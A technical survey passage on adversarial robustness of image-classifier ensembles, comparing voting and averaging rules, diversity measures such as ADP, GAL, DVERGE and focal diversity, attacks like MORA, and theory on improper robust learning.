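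Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, revised the rule. If every network trained on a class votes for it, the system averages the probabilities from those networks only. If no class has such support, it averages all the networks and rejects the picture unless some class exceeds 0.5. With the full set of 2K + 1 networks, this threshold needs no tuning. The K networks not trained on a class give it a probability of 0, and a network that votes for another class gives it at most ½. So if even one of the K + 1 networks trained on a class votes for another, the class's average is at most (K + ½)/(2K + 1), or ½. In effect, for digits, where K = 10, the system accepts a digit only if all 11 networks trained on it vote for it, and otherwise rejects the picture.

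The revised ensemble did better in white-box tests than the systems it was compared with. On CIFAR-10, a ten-step attack succeeded on 34.20% of pictures, compared with 45.78% for five ordinary networks and 93.93% for one. Most of the improvement over a single network therefore came from using several networks. But the revised ensemble did worse than the single network on clean pictures, with an error rate of 21.25% against 12.11% when Abbasi and colleagues counted both the wrong answers it accepted and the right answers it rejected.

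These results do not show whether the ensemble can withstand the 2017 attack. All the white-box tests used versions of the fast gradient sign method, with two or ten steps, and followed the gradient of the averaged output. Abbasi and colleagues never ran the stronger optimisation attack, which had beaten the original design on every picture, on the ensemble itself. They ran it only on other networks and then transferred the resulting adversarial pictures to the ensemble. In one such test, the system failed to reject 26% of 100 MNIST pictures made against a substitute ensemble, although some were so distorted that a person might misread them too.

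### The ranking of rules depends on the attacker

He and colleagues compared combinations with their parts, but did not compare voting with averaging. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) did compare the two, in much larger groups of 72 members for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Each member transforms the picture, for instance by rotating, compressing or smoothing it, and passes it to a network trained on pictures transformed in the same way. The paper compared four rules, which were to pick a member at random, take a majority vote, take a vote in which each member names its two most probable classes, or average the outputs.

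The comparison of these rules used only pictures made to fool an undefended network, by an attacker who did not know a defence existed. Random choice has the members' average error by construction, and pooling the outputs usually did better. On one set of CIFAR-100 pictures, random choice had an error rate of 52.25%, an adversarially trained network 50.4% and logit averaging 34.64%. On MNIST, logit averaging or the top-two vote made the fewest errors, by a small margin. This test probably favours pooling, because the pictures were not aimed at the members. The members' errors were therefore more likely to be spread over different classes, where a vote or an average can outweigh them.

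The majority vote fared worse once the attacker knew about it. Meng and colleagues attacked the 22 members one at a time, adding a small one-step perturbation for each until enough of them were wrong or the total change reached a limit, set as a fraction of the original picture's length as a vector. The attack succeeded on 7.4% of pictures with a limit of 0.05, fooling about one member on average, and on 71.8% with a limit of 0.275, fooling about 18. A second attack, against averaged outputs, also succeeded more often when the attacker knew about more members, without needing larger perturbations.

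Meng and colleagues note that the strongest adversarial images took 34 seconds each to make, 170 times as long as in the first test, and argue that their distortion would make them detectable. But the average change was 0.2192, not far above the 0.1963 of the strongest one-step images in their test with an attacker who didn't know about the defence. The attack was also crude, since it never searched for a single small change that would fool many members of the ensemble at once.

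They then added a detector to the MNIST system, and it caught 89.8% of the white-box pictures. They had adapted it from Feinman's detector, which missed at least 92% of the CIFAR-10 pictures made against the other two detectors. Nobody had made the MNIST pictures to fool the added detector either, so their reported accuracy of over 90% for the detector and vote together does not apply to an attacker who knows about both.

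Transfer attacks are a test of intermediate difficulty, in which the attacker knows there is a defence but has to work on substitute networks. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, trained members separately, with different data, architectures and optimisers. They report that this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 40% against Common Weakness, one of the strongest transfer attacks, and lowered clean accuracy by at most 13.5%.

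Their analysis also shows why the gain depends on hiding the members. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ that of the substitute's. For a small ℓ₂ budget ε, a step along ĝ raises the target's loss by about

ε · ‖g‖ · cos(ĝ, g)

where the cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way. Making the networks more varied lowers the cosine. An attacker who has the real gradient simply uses g, gets a cosine of 1 and raises the loss by ε‖g‖. Andreina and colleagues also ask how the choice of aggregation scheme affects robustness, but they test it with transfer attacks. A scheme that does well in that comparison could still do poorly against an attacker with access to the members.

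### Why summing the members' losses understates vulnerability

An attacker with full access who maximises the summed loss can still waste effort on a member that is already wrong, as with the cat photograph. Suppose three members choose between two classes, and their probabilities for the correct class are 0.02, 0.60 and 0.99. Each member's influence on the gradient of the summed cross-entropy loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is that probability.

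| Member | Probability of correct class | Weight in summed loss, 1 − p | Weight by effect on the average, 2p(1 − p), or 0 if already wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The summed loss puts most of its weight on A, which is already wrong. Pushing A's probability for the correct class down to 0 would leave two correct votes and an average of 0.53, so both rules would still be right. Lowering B's probability from 0.60 to 0.48 would defeat both rules. If the change that fools B is the opposite of the change that fools A, the summed gradient moves the picture away from fooling B, because A's weight is larger. The attack then stalls and the tester records the picture as robust, although an adversarial example may be close by.

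*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) is an attack built around this problem. For each member m, it computes a margin kₘ, the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any wrong class, which is negative when the member is wrong. The combined output also has a margin, k, and the attack succeeds when k falls below zero. MORA weights each member by ∂k/∂kₘ, the rate at which the combined margin changes with that member's margin, and gives no weight to members that are already wrong. With averaged probabilities and two classes, these weights match the last column of the table up to a constant factor. A vote's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attack replaces the vote with a smooth approximation.

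At each step, the attack recomputes the weights, takes the weighted sum of the members' logits, and mixes it with the ordinary combined output before computing the loss. Using logits also avoids the flat regions that softmax creates when a member is very confident, where an attack on averaged probabilities gets almost no gradient.

### Votes and averages under the reweighted attack

Yu and colleagues applied MORA to CIFAR-10 ensembles trained with ADP, GAL, TRS and DVERGE, four methods that try to stop adversarial examples from transferring between members. They combined the members of each ensemble in three ways. The table gives the robust accuracy of eight-member ensembles at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, less than a third of the usual 8/255. Each cell shows accuracy under PGD with 500 steps in total, followed by accuracy under the strongest version of MORA.

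| Training method | Probability averaging | Majority vote | Logit averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.22 → 1.32 | 12.53 → 1.65 | 3.57 → 1.93 |
| GAL | 53.39 → 27.44 | 49.56 → 20.16 | 53.67 → 30.66 |
| TRS | 18.02 → 15.64 | 14.57 → 10.69 | 19.20 → 18.17 |
| DVERGE | 59.13 → 55.57 | 53.72 → 46.10 | 60.95 → 60.49 |

How much PGD overestimated robust accuracy depended partly on the combination rule. For DVERGE, the overestimate was 7.6 percentage points with voting but only 0.5 with logit averaging, although the training method was the same. Voting and probability averaging therefore cause gradient masking of their own. The most extreme case was a vote of three ADP members, whose robust accuracy was 41.62% under a standard test and 0.29% under MORA. AutoAttack was more reliable than PGD but still overestimated robust accuracy considerably. It gave 37.46% for GAL's eight-member probability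 average, ten points more than MORA did.

Under the stronger attack, logit averaging kept the highest accuracy with all four training methods. Voting had the lowest with every method except ADP, where no combination rule worked. This ranking is surprising, because MORA could often defeat an eight-member ensemble by fooling two members under logit averaging or three under probability averaging, but had to fool at least four under voting. The number of members an attacker must fool is evidently a poor guide to how hard the attack is.

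One possible explanation is that, under voting, the attacker can make the members that are easiest to fool narrowly wrong, and each of them still counts as a full vote. The same small errors barely move a logit average if the other members are still right by a wide margin. A single member with huge logits could dominate the average, as in the earlier cat example, but that is less likely here because the members shared an architecture and a training method.

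No combination rule protected these ensembles against a moderately larger perturbation budget. Yu and colleagues tested 36 combinations of training method, ensemble size and rule at a budget of 0.02, and 27 of them had a robust accuracy of 2% or less. The main exception was the training method DVERGE, whose eight-member ensembles reached 11.47% to 23.31%, depending on the rule. They attribute this to its training, in which members learn from adversarial examples made against one another, somewhat as in adversarial training. At 0.03, just below the usual budget, every combination fell below 5%.

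### How well defended the members were

These failures mostly involve combinations of weak classifiers. He and colleagues, Abbasi and colleagues, and Meng and colleagues tested no combination that contained an adversarially trained classifier, and MORA's main comparison included none either. The failures are good evidence that voting or averaging cannot turn fragile classifiers into a robust system, but much weaker evidence about combining classifiers that are already robust on their own.

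Yu and colleagues ran one such test, on DVERGE ensembles with adversarial training added. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, these ensembles kept between 34.03% and 42.65% robust accuracy, compared with less than 5% without adversarial training. Voting was again the weakest rule, and its robustness was again the easiest to overestimate. With three members, it kept 55.35% accuracy against PGD but only 38.24% against MORA. Larger ensembles were also less robust. Going from three to eight members raised the clean accuracy of probability averaging by almost three points but lowered its robust accuracy by 3.3 points.

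## Do diversity measures pick members that resist attack together?

Adversarially training the members of DVERGE ensembles raised the ensembles' robust accuracy far more than changing the combination rule did, so a designer has good reason to choose members carefully. Attacking every possible team thoroughly would take a great deal of computing, because ten trained models can form 1,013 different teams of two or more (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Promoting High Diversity Ensemble Learning with EnsembleBench*). A designer can use less computing by scoring how differently the members of each team behave, with a diversity measure, and keeping the teams with the highest scores.

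An attacker succeeds by finding one picture that fools enough members at once. Diversity measures instead compare the members' errors on ordinary pictures, the probabilities they give to wrong classes, their gradients, or the results of attacks on one member at a time, all of which are easier to compute.

### Errors on ordinary pictures

Suppose that members A and B each label the same 100 unaltered pictures.

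| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 86 | 5 |
| A wrong | 5 | 4 |

Both members have a clean accuracy of 91%. Of the n pictures, both members get a = 86 right, only A gets b = 5 right, only B gets c = 5 right, and both get d = 4 wrong. Four common measures then take these values.

| Measure | Formula | Value | More diverse if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | (b + c) / n | 0.10 | higher |
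| Q-statistic | (ad − bc) / (ad + bc) | 0.86 | lower |
| Kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.39 | lower |
| Double fault | d / n | 0.04 | lower |

The two members agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 90% of the pictures. Chance agreement, the rate expected from two independent members with the same accuracies, is 0.91² + 0.09², or about 84%. The Q-statistic runs from −1 to 1 and is around 0 for independent members.

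The measures can rank teams differently. If A and B were both right on 45 pictures and both wrong on 45, with the other ten split as before, their disagreement would still be 0.10, but their double fault would rise from 0.04 to 0.45. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show whether a pair is inaccurate.

In 2003, Kuncheva and Whitaker compared ten diversity measures and cast doubt on their use for building ensembles, even without an attacker. Most of the measures rose and fell together, but they were only weakly related to the accuracy of a majority vote.

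Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*, tried using kappa to choose defenders. They made adversarial examples against MobileNet, a classifier for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), and passed them to teams drawn from a small pool of other networks. Averaged over twelve attacks, the best low-kappa team labelled 95.1% of the pictures correctly. A team picked at random from the three low-kappa teams got 89.3% right, less than the 92.8% for a random team chosen without kappa and almost the same as the 89.2% for Inception V3, a single network from the pool. Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that paper, concede that the team with the best kappa sometimes does no better than a random one.

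The test was also easy, because the attacker targeted only MobileNet. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed ensemble is "just another target model" to an attacker with full knowledge, and that existing attacks can break it.

### Focal diversity

*Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (Wu, Chow and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure called focal diversity. It takes each member in turn as the focal member and measures how much the team disagrees on only the cases that member gets wrong. In the example, A is wrong on nine pictures and B is right on five of those, so the score with A as the focal member is 5/9, or 0.56. For the inaccurate pair, which has the same overall disagreement, the score is 5/50, or 0.10. The final score is a weighted average over the focal members, after rescaling.

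A second version of the score handles more than two members at a time. Among the inputs that the focal member gets wrong, let p(1) be the chance that a randomly chosen member is wrong and p(2) the chance that two different randomly chosen members are both wrong. The score is 1 − p(2)/p(1), which is 1 if no two members ever fail together and 0 if they always fail together.

The paper applies focal diversity to object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a photograph and label them. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the boxes and labels are more accurate. On PASCAL VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs, a three-detector team with high focal diversity scored 84.15 and one with low focal diversity scored 80.31. But all four low-diversity teams in that comparison contained CenterNet, the weakest detector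 in the pool, and none of the four high-diversity teams did. The gap may therefore come from the members' accuracy as much as from their diversity.

The attack tests have a similar problem. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to only one detector. An attack designed to cause wrong labels, with a budget of 8/255, cut the mAP of the detector SSD512 from 73.11 to 1.20. On the same attacked pictures, a team of SSD512 and two other detectors scored 65.93, while a team of SSD512 and one other scored 40.00. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller team's lower focal diversity, but the attacked detector also makes up half of the smaller team and only a third of the larger one. Adding CenterNet to the team of three raised its mAP under attack to 68.36, even though it lowered the score on unaltered pictures. This suggests that the number of members that were not attacked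 was at least part of the reason.

These results show that a team can outvote one compromised member, but not how focal diversity relates to robustness when the attacker targets the whole team.

### The same clean errors, opposite joint failures

No diversity measure computed from errors on unaltered pictures can show whether members resist attack together, because two pairs of members can make identical errors on those pictures and respond in opposite ways to an attack. Suppose an attacker can change two features of a picture, by amounts s and t between −1 and 1, and two pairs of models both produce the table of 86, 5, 5 and 4 above. On the 86 pictures that both members of a pair get right, the two pairs behave as follows.

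| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First member fails if | s > 0.8 | s > 0.8 |
| Second member fails if | t > 0.8 | s < −0.8 |
| Attack on the first member alone | s = 1, t = 0; the second stays right | s = 1, t = 0; the second stays right |
| Attack on the second member alone | s = 0, t = 1; the first stays right | s = −1, t = 0; the first stays right |
| Attack on both | s = 1, t = 1; both fail | impossible |

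The two pairs have the same disagreement, Q-statistic, kappa, double fault and focal diversity. Yet an attacker can make both members of pair 1 fail at once on all 86 pictures, but cannot do this to pair 2 on any of them. Under attack, ideal selection, which picks a correct member whenever there is one, would classify all 86 pictures correctly with pair 2 and none with pair 1.

Attacks on single members do not transfer in either pair. Low transfer means only that the change that fools one member does not fool the other; the two changes may still be compatible. In pair 1, the attacker can make both changes at once.

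The size of the perturbation needed to change both features depends on how the budget measures distance. Under the ℓ∞ distance, changing both takes no larger a perturbation than changing one, because only the largest change counts. Under the ℓ₂ distance, the joint attack needs √2 times the distance, and with N members that each respond to a separate feature it needs √N times. Real networks share many features and respond to them in more complicated ways, so most pairs will fall between these two extremes.

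### Diversity among the wrong answers

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) is the best-known attempt to train for diversity directly. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, argue that modern networks make so few errors on their training images that making those errors more diverse would reduce accuracy too much. They instead compare the probabilities that members assign to the wrong classes, so every member can still predict the right one.

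For each member, they drop the probability of the correct class and scale the remaining probabilities into a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is

det(MᵀM)

This determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. It is 1 if the vectors are all perpendicular and 0 if two of them coincide. Suppose two members each give a cat photograph a probability of 0.7 for cat. The diversity is 1 if one gives its remaining 0.3 to dog and the other gives it to frog, 0 if both give it to dog, and 0.5 if one gives it to dog and the other splits it equally between dog and frog.

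ADP trains all the members together to minimise

Σ Lₖ − α · H(p̄) − β · log det(MᵀM)

where Lₖ is the cross-entropy loss of member k, p̄ is the average of the members' probabilities, and H is entropy, which is higher when p̄ is more spread out. The entropy term is essential. The determinant depends only on how a member divides its leftover probability, not on how much is left over, so Pang and colleagues prove that without the entropy term the best solution is the ordinary one, in which every member gives the correct class a probability of 1. With ten classes, three members and their setting of α = 2, solving their equation gives a probability of about 0.59 for the correct class and 0.14 for each of three wrong classes, with a different three for each member.

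They expect this to reduce transfer, since a picture that pushes one member towards dog should push the others towards something else. But the determinant does not measure how far a picture has to change before a member stops choosing the correct class. If an attacker can make three members choose three different wrong classes, the combined answer may still be wrong.

The first results were encouraging. Against ten-step PGD at a budget of 0.01, an ADP ensemble of three networks reached 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 23.4% for the same networks trained normally. Training with the entropy term alone gave 43.2%, so most of the gain did not require the diversity term. But entropy training also increased the measured diversity, so this comparison does not fully separate the two effects.

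Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the ensemble appeared to beat adversarial training under some attacks, which was unlikely for a method that never trains on attacked pictures. They also noticed that an attack starting from the original picture worked better than one with a random start. They suspected that ten steps were too few for the attacks to finish. Using the original networks and code, they strengthened the attack one change at a time, keeping the budget at 0.01.

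| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD with ten steps, as originally reported | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, run three times on each picture | 7% |
| An added attack that works back from a misclassified picture | 5% |
| The added attack, repeated on the remaining pictures | 0% |

PGD with a suitable step size and enough steps removed most of the apparent robustness. The added attack removed the rest. It starts from a heavily altered picture that the system already gets wrong and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. Nothing in this sequence exploited a weakness specific to the diversity term.

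The re-evaluation covers ADP without adversarial training. Pang and colleagues also reported that adding ADP to adversarially trained members raised accuracy from 32.8% to 36.2% under PGD at a budget of 0.02. That test used the same ten steps, so the gain is unconfirmed. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences said to improve on adversarial training in this way were less robust than adversarial training alone.

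In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) found that ADP did not help against an attacker without access to the networks, even though such an attacker relies on transfer. Their attacker trained a substitute network on the defended system's answers and made adversarial examples against the substitute. The ADP ensemble did slightly worse than a single undefended network on CIFAR-10 and about the same on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. These results mostly held whether the attacker started with all of the original training data or only a fraction of it.

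Mahmood and colleagues had no adequate explanation for the CIFAR-10 result, especially since ADP slightly improved clean accuracy. Low transfer between members might give little protection because the attack's substitute model learns from the ensemble's combined answers and so imitates the whole system. Images made against the substitute do not have to transfer from one member to another.

Building the networks differently can also fail to make them resist attack together. The EMPIR defence takes a majority vote of three networks that store their weights and intermediate results at different numerical precisions. Tramèr and colleagues reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5% at about the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget by running 100 steps of PGD on the members' averaged probabilities, without even adapting the loss to the vote.

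### Gradients

A gradient-based measure can distinguish the two pairs in the earlier example. The members' loss gradients are perpendicular in pair 1 (cosine 0) and opposite in pair 2 (cosine −1), so in pair 2 any small step that raises one member's loss lowers the other's.

Wu and colleagues derive how this affects an ensemble. They define vulnerability as the largest change in the members' average loss that a small perturbation can cause. For an ℓ₂ budget, and members whose gradients have the same variance σ² and a mean of zero, it is proportional to

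√(σ²/N) · √(1 + (2/N) Σ ρᵢⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the gradients of members i and j. N identical members are as vulnerable as one, while N members with uncorrelated gradients are less vulnerable by a factor of √N. This matches the extra distance in the ℓ₂ version of the earlier example. It is a modest gain, since four uncorrelated members only halve the vulnerability. The formula also holds only for very small steps, and it concerns the average loss, which is a poor proxy for the combined decision.

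In 2019 Kariyappa and Qureshi turned the idea into a training method, usually called GAL after its gradient alignment loss. It computes the cosine between every two members' gradients on each training picture and penalises a smooth version of the largest one, so that the members' gradients point in different directions. Two members can reach a cosine of −1, but in a larger ensemble not every pair can. The squared length of the sum of N unit vectors is N plus twice the sum of their pairwise cosines. Since this cannot be negative, the average cosine cannot fall below −1/(N − 1), which is −0.5 for three members and about −0.14 for eight.

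Opposed gradients also make testing harder. If they cancel out, the average loss is flat at the original picture, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow at first, even if there are adversarial examples nearby. This may be part of why PGD overestimated the robust accuracy of GAL ensembles so much in the MORA tests.

A gradient describes a network only near the point where it is computed, so two members can have perpendicular gradients on the original picture and nearly parallel ones a few steps away. TRS therefore pushes the members' gradients towards being perpendicular and also searches the neighbourhood of each training picture for points with large gradients, which it penalises. This penalty keeps each member's loss from changing quickly. It also matters for a pair like pair 1, whose perpendicular gradients did nothing to stop a joint attack under an ℓ∞ budget. If neither member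 responds strongly to any feature, the attacker gains less from changing all of them.

### Transfer between members

The most direct of the common diversity measures uses real attacks. A transfer matrix, like the earlier one for three detectors, records how often pictures made to fool one member also fool each of the others. The designer then prefers teams with low rates.

DVERGE trains for this outcome. It takes two photographs, such as one of a cat and one of a truck, and makes small changes to the truck photograph until one member's inner layers respond as they do to the cat, though a person still sees a truck. The other members then train to label the altered photograph as a truck, so they learn not to depend on the features that misled the first member. Each member trains this way on examples made against the others.

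A transfer matrix is more useful for ruling teams out than for choosing them. If a picture made against one member also fools a second, it is already a joint adversarial example, so a high transfer rate proves that the two members can fail together. A low rate is much weaker evidence that they can't, as pair 1 showed.

ADP is a real example of this. Pang and colleagues measured the transfer matrix at a budget of 0.05 and found that attacks transferred far less often between ADP members than between ordinary networks. Yet the attacks on the whole ensemble reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.01. Weak attacks may partly explain the low transfer rates, since an example that barely fools its own target is unlikely to fool another network. Stopping an attack too early can therefore be enough to make the transfer matrix look better.

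In the main MORA comparison, which attacked whole ensembles, DVERGE did best of the four training methods and ADP did worst. This is some evidence that training against attack outcomes, as DVERGE does, helps more than spreading out the wrong answers, as ADP does. But the comparison was between complete training methods, so it cannot show whether choosing models with a low transfer rate from an already trained pool would give the best ensemble.

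The most relevant quantity is double fault measured on pictures made to fool both members at once. With a perfect attack, the double fault of a two-member team is exactly 100% minus its selection ceiling. For a majority vote of three, the equivalent is the share of pictures on which an attacker can fool at least two members at once. Measuring either quantity requires a separate joint attack on every candidate team, which is the computation that diversity measures were meant to avoid. A designer can still avoid some of it by using the transfer matrix to discard pairs with high transfer, then attacking only the remaining teams.

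### When more diversity makes an ensemble worse

Even a measure with an exact mathematical link to the ensemble's loss can mislead. Wood and colleagues worked out such a link in 2023, and Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, set it out for classifiers combined by a geometric mean of their probabilities, which amounts to averaging their logits:

ensemble loss = average loss of the members − diversity

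Diversity here is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) between the ensemble's probabilities and each member's. It is never negative, so the ensemble's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members. If the members' losses stay the same, more diversity always lowers the ensemble's loss.

In practice, they rarely stay the same. One example compares the three members from the first cat photograph, where A and B were right and C was confidently wrong, with a team that has a second copy of A instead of C.

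| Team | Average member loss | Diversity | Ensemble loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and a copy of A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | cat |
| A, B and C | 3.17 | 1.55 | 1.62 | dog |

The second team is more than thirty times as diverse, but it misclassifies the picture. Its diversity cancels only about half of the loss that C adds. An attacker can raise diversity in the same way by fooling one member of a team that previously agreed, so high diversity on attacked pictures may mean that the attack is working.

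Explicitly maximising diversity during training can also make the individual members worse, and thereby the ensemble, as Wood and colleagues found (cited by Veselý and Jitaru). ADP's members were slightly worse on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, with error rates of 9.3% to 9.9%, compared with 8.3% to 8.7% for ordinary networks, although the ADP ensemble as a whole did slightly better than an ordinary one.

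The experiments of Veselý and Jitaru also gave mixed results. They trained groups of small expert networks along with routers, which are networks that decide how much weight each expert gets on each input. Using more routers made the experts more diverse but individually less accurate, which offset part of the benefit. Training the routers to increase diversity among the experts improved average performance on three of four tasks, while training them to increase diversity among the routers themselves had no consistent effect. These experiments measured loss without an attacker. Under attack, the equation still holds for every picture, but the attacker chooses the picture and so determines both the members' losses and their diversity.

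## When does voting over defended models help?

The best evidence for a plain vote comes from networks that each resist attack on their own. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* took networks trained with published defences and, without changing them, combined their votes on CIFAR-10 images. One group of three had a network trained with ordinary adversarial training, one with TRADES, and one with MART, a variant of adversarial training that concentrates on training images the network gets wrong. The table below shows results for single networks under AutoAttack and for votes under a version of AutoAttack adapted to voting.

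| System | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.94% |
| TRADES | 54.08% |
| MART | 54.86% |
| Vote of three TRADES networks | 54.9% |
| Vote of two TRADES networks and the ordinary one | 56.03% |
| Vote of the ordinary, TRADES and MART networks | 57.32% |
| Vote of the best three from a pool of seven | 59.84% |

The paper's summary gives the budget as 8/255, while its description of the experiments gives 0.03, which is slightly smaller.

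The mixed vote beat its best member by about 2.5 percentage points. Variety evidently mattered, because a vote among three TRADES networks with different random starting weights beat a single one by less than a point. Replacing one of the three with the ordinary network, which is seven points less robust, raised the vote's robustness by another 1.1 points.

The mixed vote also scored 57.32%, higher than its members' separate scores would suggest. If their failures were independent, a robust majority (at least two members each correct on the whole perturbation set) would exist on 53.0% of pictures. If the weaker members failed on every picture where a stronger member failed, the figure would be 54.08%. One likely reason for the vote's higher score is that an attacker can sometimes fool two members separately but not with the same altered picture. The attack may also have missed some altered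 pictures that would have fooled the vote.

### Voting or adding logits

The same three networks reached only 51.9% when the researchers added their logits, less than TRADES or MART achieved alone. On the pictures the attack made against the sum, TRADES was still right 65.5% of the time and MART 66.8%, but the ordinary network only 48.8%. Its logits pulled the sum towards the wrong class, as member C's did in the first cat photograph.

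With three TRADES networks, however, adding logits beat voting, 56.4% to 54.9%. This fits the MORA tests, where the members of each ensemble shared a training method and logit averaging usually beat voting. The results favour adding logits when the members are alike, and voting when their training differs enough that one member's logits can dominate.

The vote kept its advantage when the researchers repeated the comparison with five defences whose robust accuracies were within 0.7 points of each other, so unequal robustness was not the only reason for it. The best vote reached 59.17%, and the best logit sum they tested reached 57.9%. However, the comparison is only fair if the attacks were equally strong, and a sum of logits is easier to attack well because it has a usable gradient.

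### Attacks built for a vote

Earlier work had usually attacked a vote by attacking the sum of the members' logits instead. The paper's main alternative, the weakest-attacked method, works as follows:

1. Check whether the vote is already wrong, and stop if it is.
2. Among the members that are still right, find the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability.
3. Take one small attack step against that member, and return to step 1.

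The attack therefore spends no steps on members that are already wrong. A vote of the ordinary, TRADES and MART networks classified 65.22% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack on the summed logits, but 57.32% under AutoAttack with the weakest-attacked method. Testing with only the first attack would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 7.9 percentage points.

Other attacks did less damage. Attacking each possible pair of members in turn left 60.59% of pictures correctly classified. RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the system's final label, left 62.57% of about 2,500 pictures correctly classified, so this test gave no sign of gradient masking. The adapted AutoAttack used only two of the usual four attacks, because the other two had found just one extra adversarial example in a trial of 1,000 pictures.

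Stronger attacks reduced both the scores and the benefit of voting. Under the paper's first set of attacks, three TRADES networks appeared to gain about three points over one, but under the adapted AutoAttack they gained only 0.8. The remaining gains could shrink further. When an attack follows one member's gradient at a time, a step that hurts that member may help another recover. MORA, which takes account of all the members at each step, appeared two years later and sharply lowered the measured accuracy of voted DVERGE networks. The voting scores in the table may fall less, since they already reflect an attack designed for voting, but they are still upper bounds.

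### Choosing three members from seven

Seven networks can form 35 groups of three, and attacking every group properly takes a lot of computation. The paper's selection procedure instead divides about 4,500 pictures equally among the seven networks and alters each picture by attacking only the network it was assigned to. It then scores each group by the number of altered pictures that at least two of its three members get right, so a member's correct answer counts only if another member is also right.

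To check the procedure, the researchers also attacked all 35 groups directly. Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.53 between the predicted and measured rankings, so the procedure put about three in four pairs of groups in the right order. In each of three runs, its top three included the group that was actually best. The procedure is therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist, but it cannot replace the final attack because it does not search for a picture that fools two members at once.

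The winning group combined ordinary adversarial training, the same training with a modified last layer, and TRADES-AWP, which also perturbs the network's weights during training. TRADES-AWP reached 57.6% alone, so the vote added 2.2 points. Without TRADES-AWP, the best vote reached 59.2%, which was 4.3 points above the strongest remaining model. A vote gains less over its best member when that member is well ahead of the others.

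The vote's 59.84% was a strong result at the time, when the best public CIFAR-10 model trained without extra data scored 56.17% on the AutoAttack leaderboard. It is still above the average of 53.44% in Bunzel's count of RobustBench models, but below the top score of 75.28%. Leaderboard entries differ in network size and training data, so the vote's improvement over its own members is the fairer measure of what voting contributes.

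### Why a vote can learn what one classifier cannot

Learning theory gives a separate reason for combining classifiers. A hypothesis class is the set of classifiers that a training method may choose from, such as all settings of the weights in one network design. A proper learner must return a member of that class, while an improper learner may return something else, such as a vote over several members. The VC dimension d of a class, a measure of its flexibility, is the largest number of pictures that its members can label in every possible way.

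In ordinary learning, a proper learner succeeds whenever the VC dimension d is finite and there is enough data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this guarantee fails under attack. They constructed a class with d at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however much data it has, even though the class always contains a perfectly robust classifier for the task.

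For example, suppose there are six photographs, all of cats, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier in the class is fragile on two of them: it labels everything "cat" except one altered version of each of those two. No two classifiers err on the same altered version. Suppose also that only four of the photographs will ever occur in use, and that the learner sees two of those four in training. Six classifiers are robust on the two training photographs, but five of them are fragile on a photograph that will occur, and the learner cannot tell which five from the training data.

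A vote of any three different classifiers solves the problem, because at most one of them errs on any altered picture. The vote is right even when all three are fragile on the original photograph. This meets condition V from the earlier table, since the majority is correct at every point even though no single member is.

### How boosting builds the vote

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class with a finite VC dimension. Their method uses robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which picks the classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on the training pictures. Adversarial training approximates this. In the simpler case, where some classifier in the class has no robust errors at all, the method has four steps:

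1. Run RERM on every small group of training pictures, with a group size proportional to d. Each resulting candidate is right on every altered version of the pictures in its group.
2. List the altered versions of all the training pictures. Where every candidate treats several versions in the same way, keep only one, so that the list is finite.
3. Give each item on the list a weight, and add to the vote a candidate that errs on less than a third of the total weight. Such a candidate exists whatever the weights are.
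4. Raise the relative weight of the items that this candidate got wrong, and return to step 3.

This is boosting, a standard way to build an accurate vote from weaker classifiers. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the voters correctly classify any given altered version of a training picture. The voters in that majority may change from one version to the next, so the method guarantees condition V but not a robust majority.

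The vote also has to work on new pictures. Each candidate depends on only a few training pictures, and a few candidates are enough to keep the majority correct. A rule that depends on so few training pictures yet classifies the whole training set correctly will probably do well on new pictures. But the number of training pictures required grows roughly with d × d*, where d* is the dual VC dimension (the same measure with the roles of pictures and classifiers swapped). d* can be nearly 2^(d+1).

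### The 2026 results

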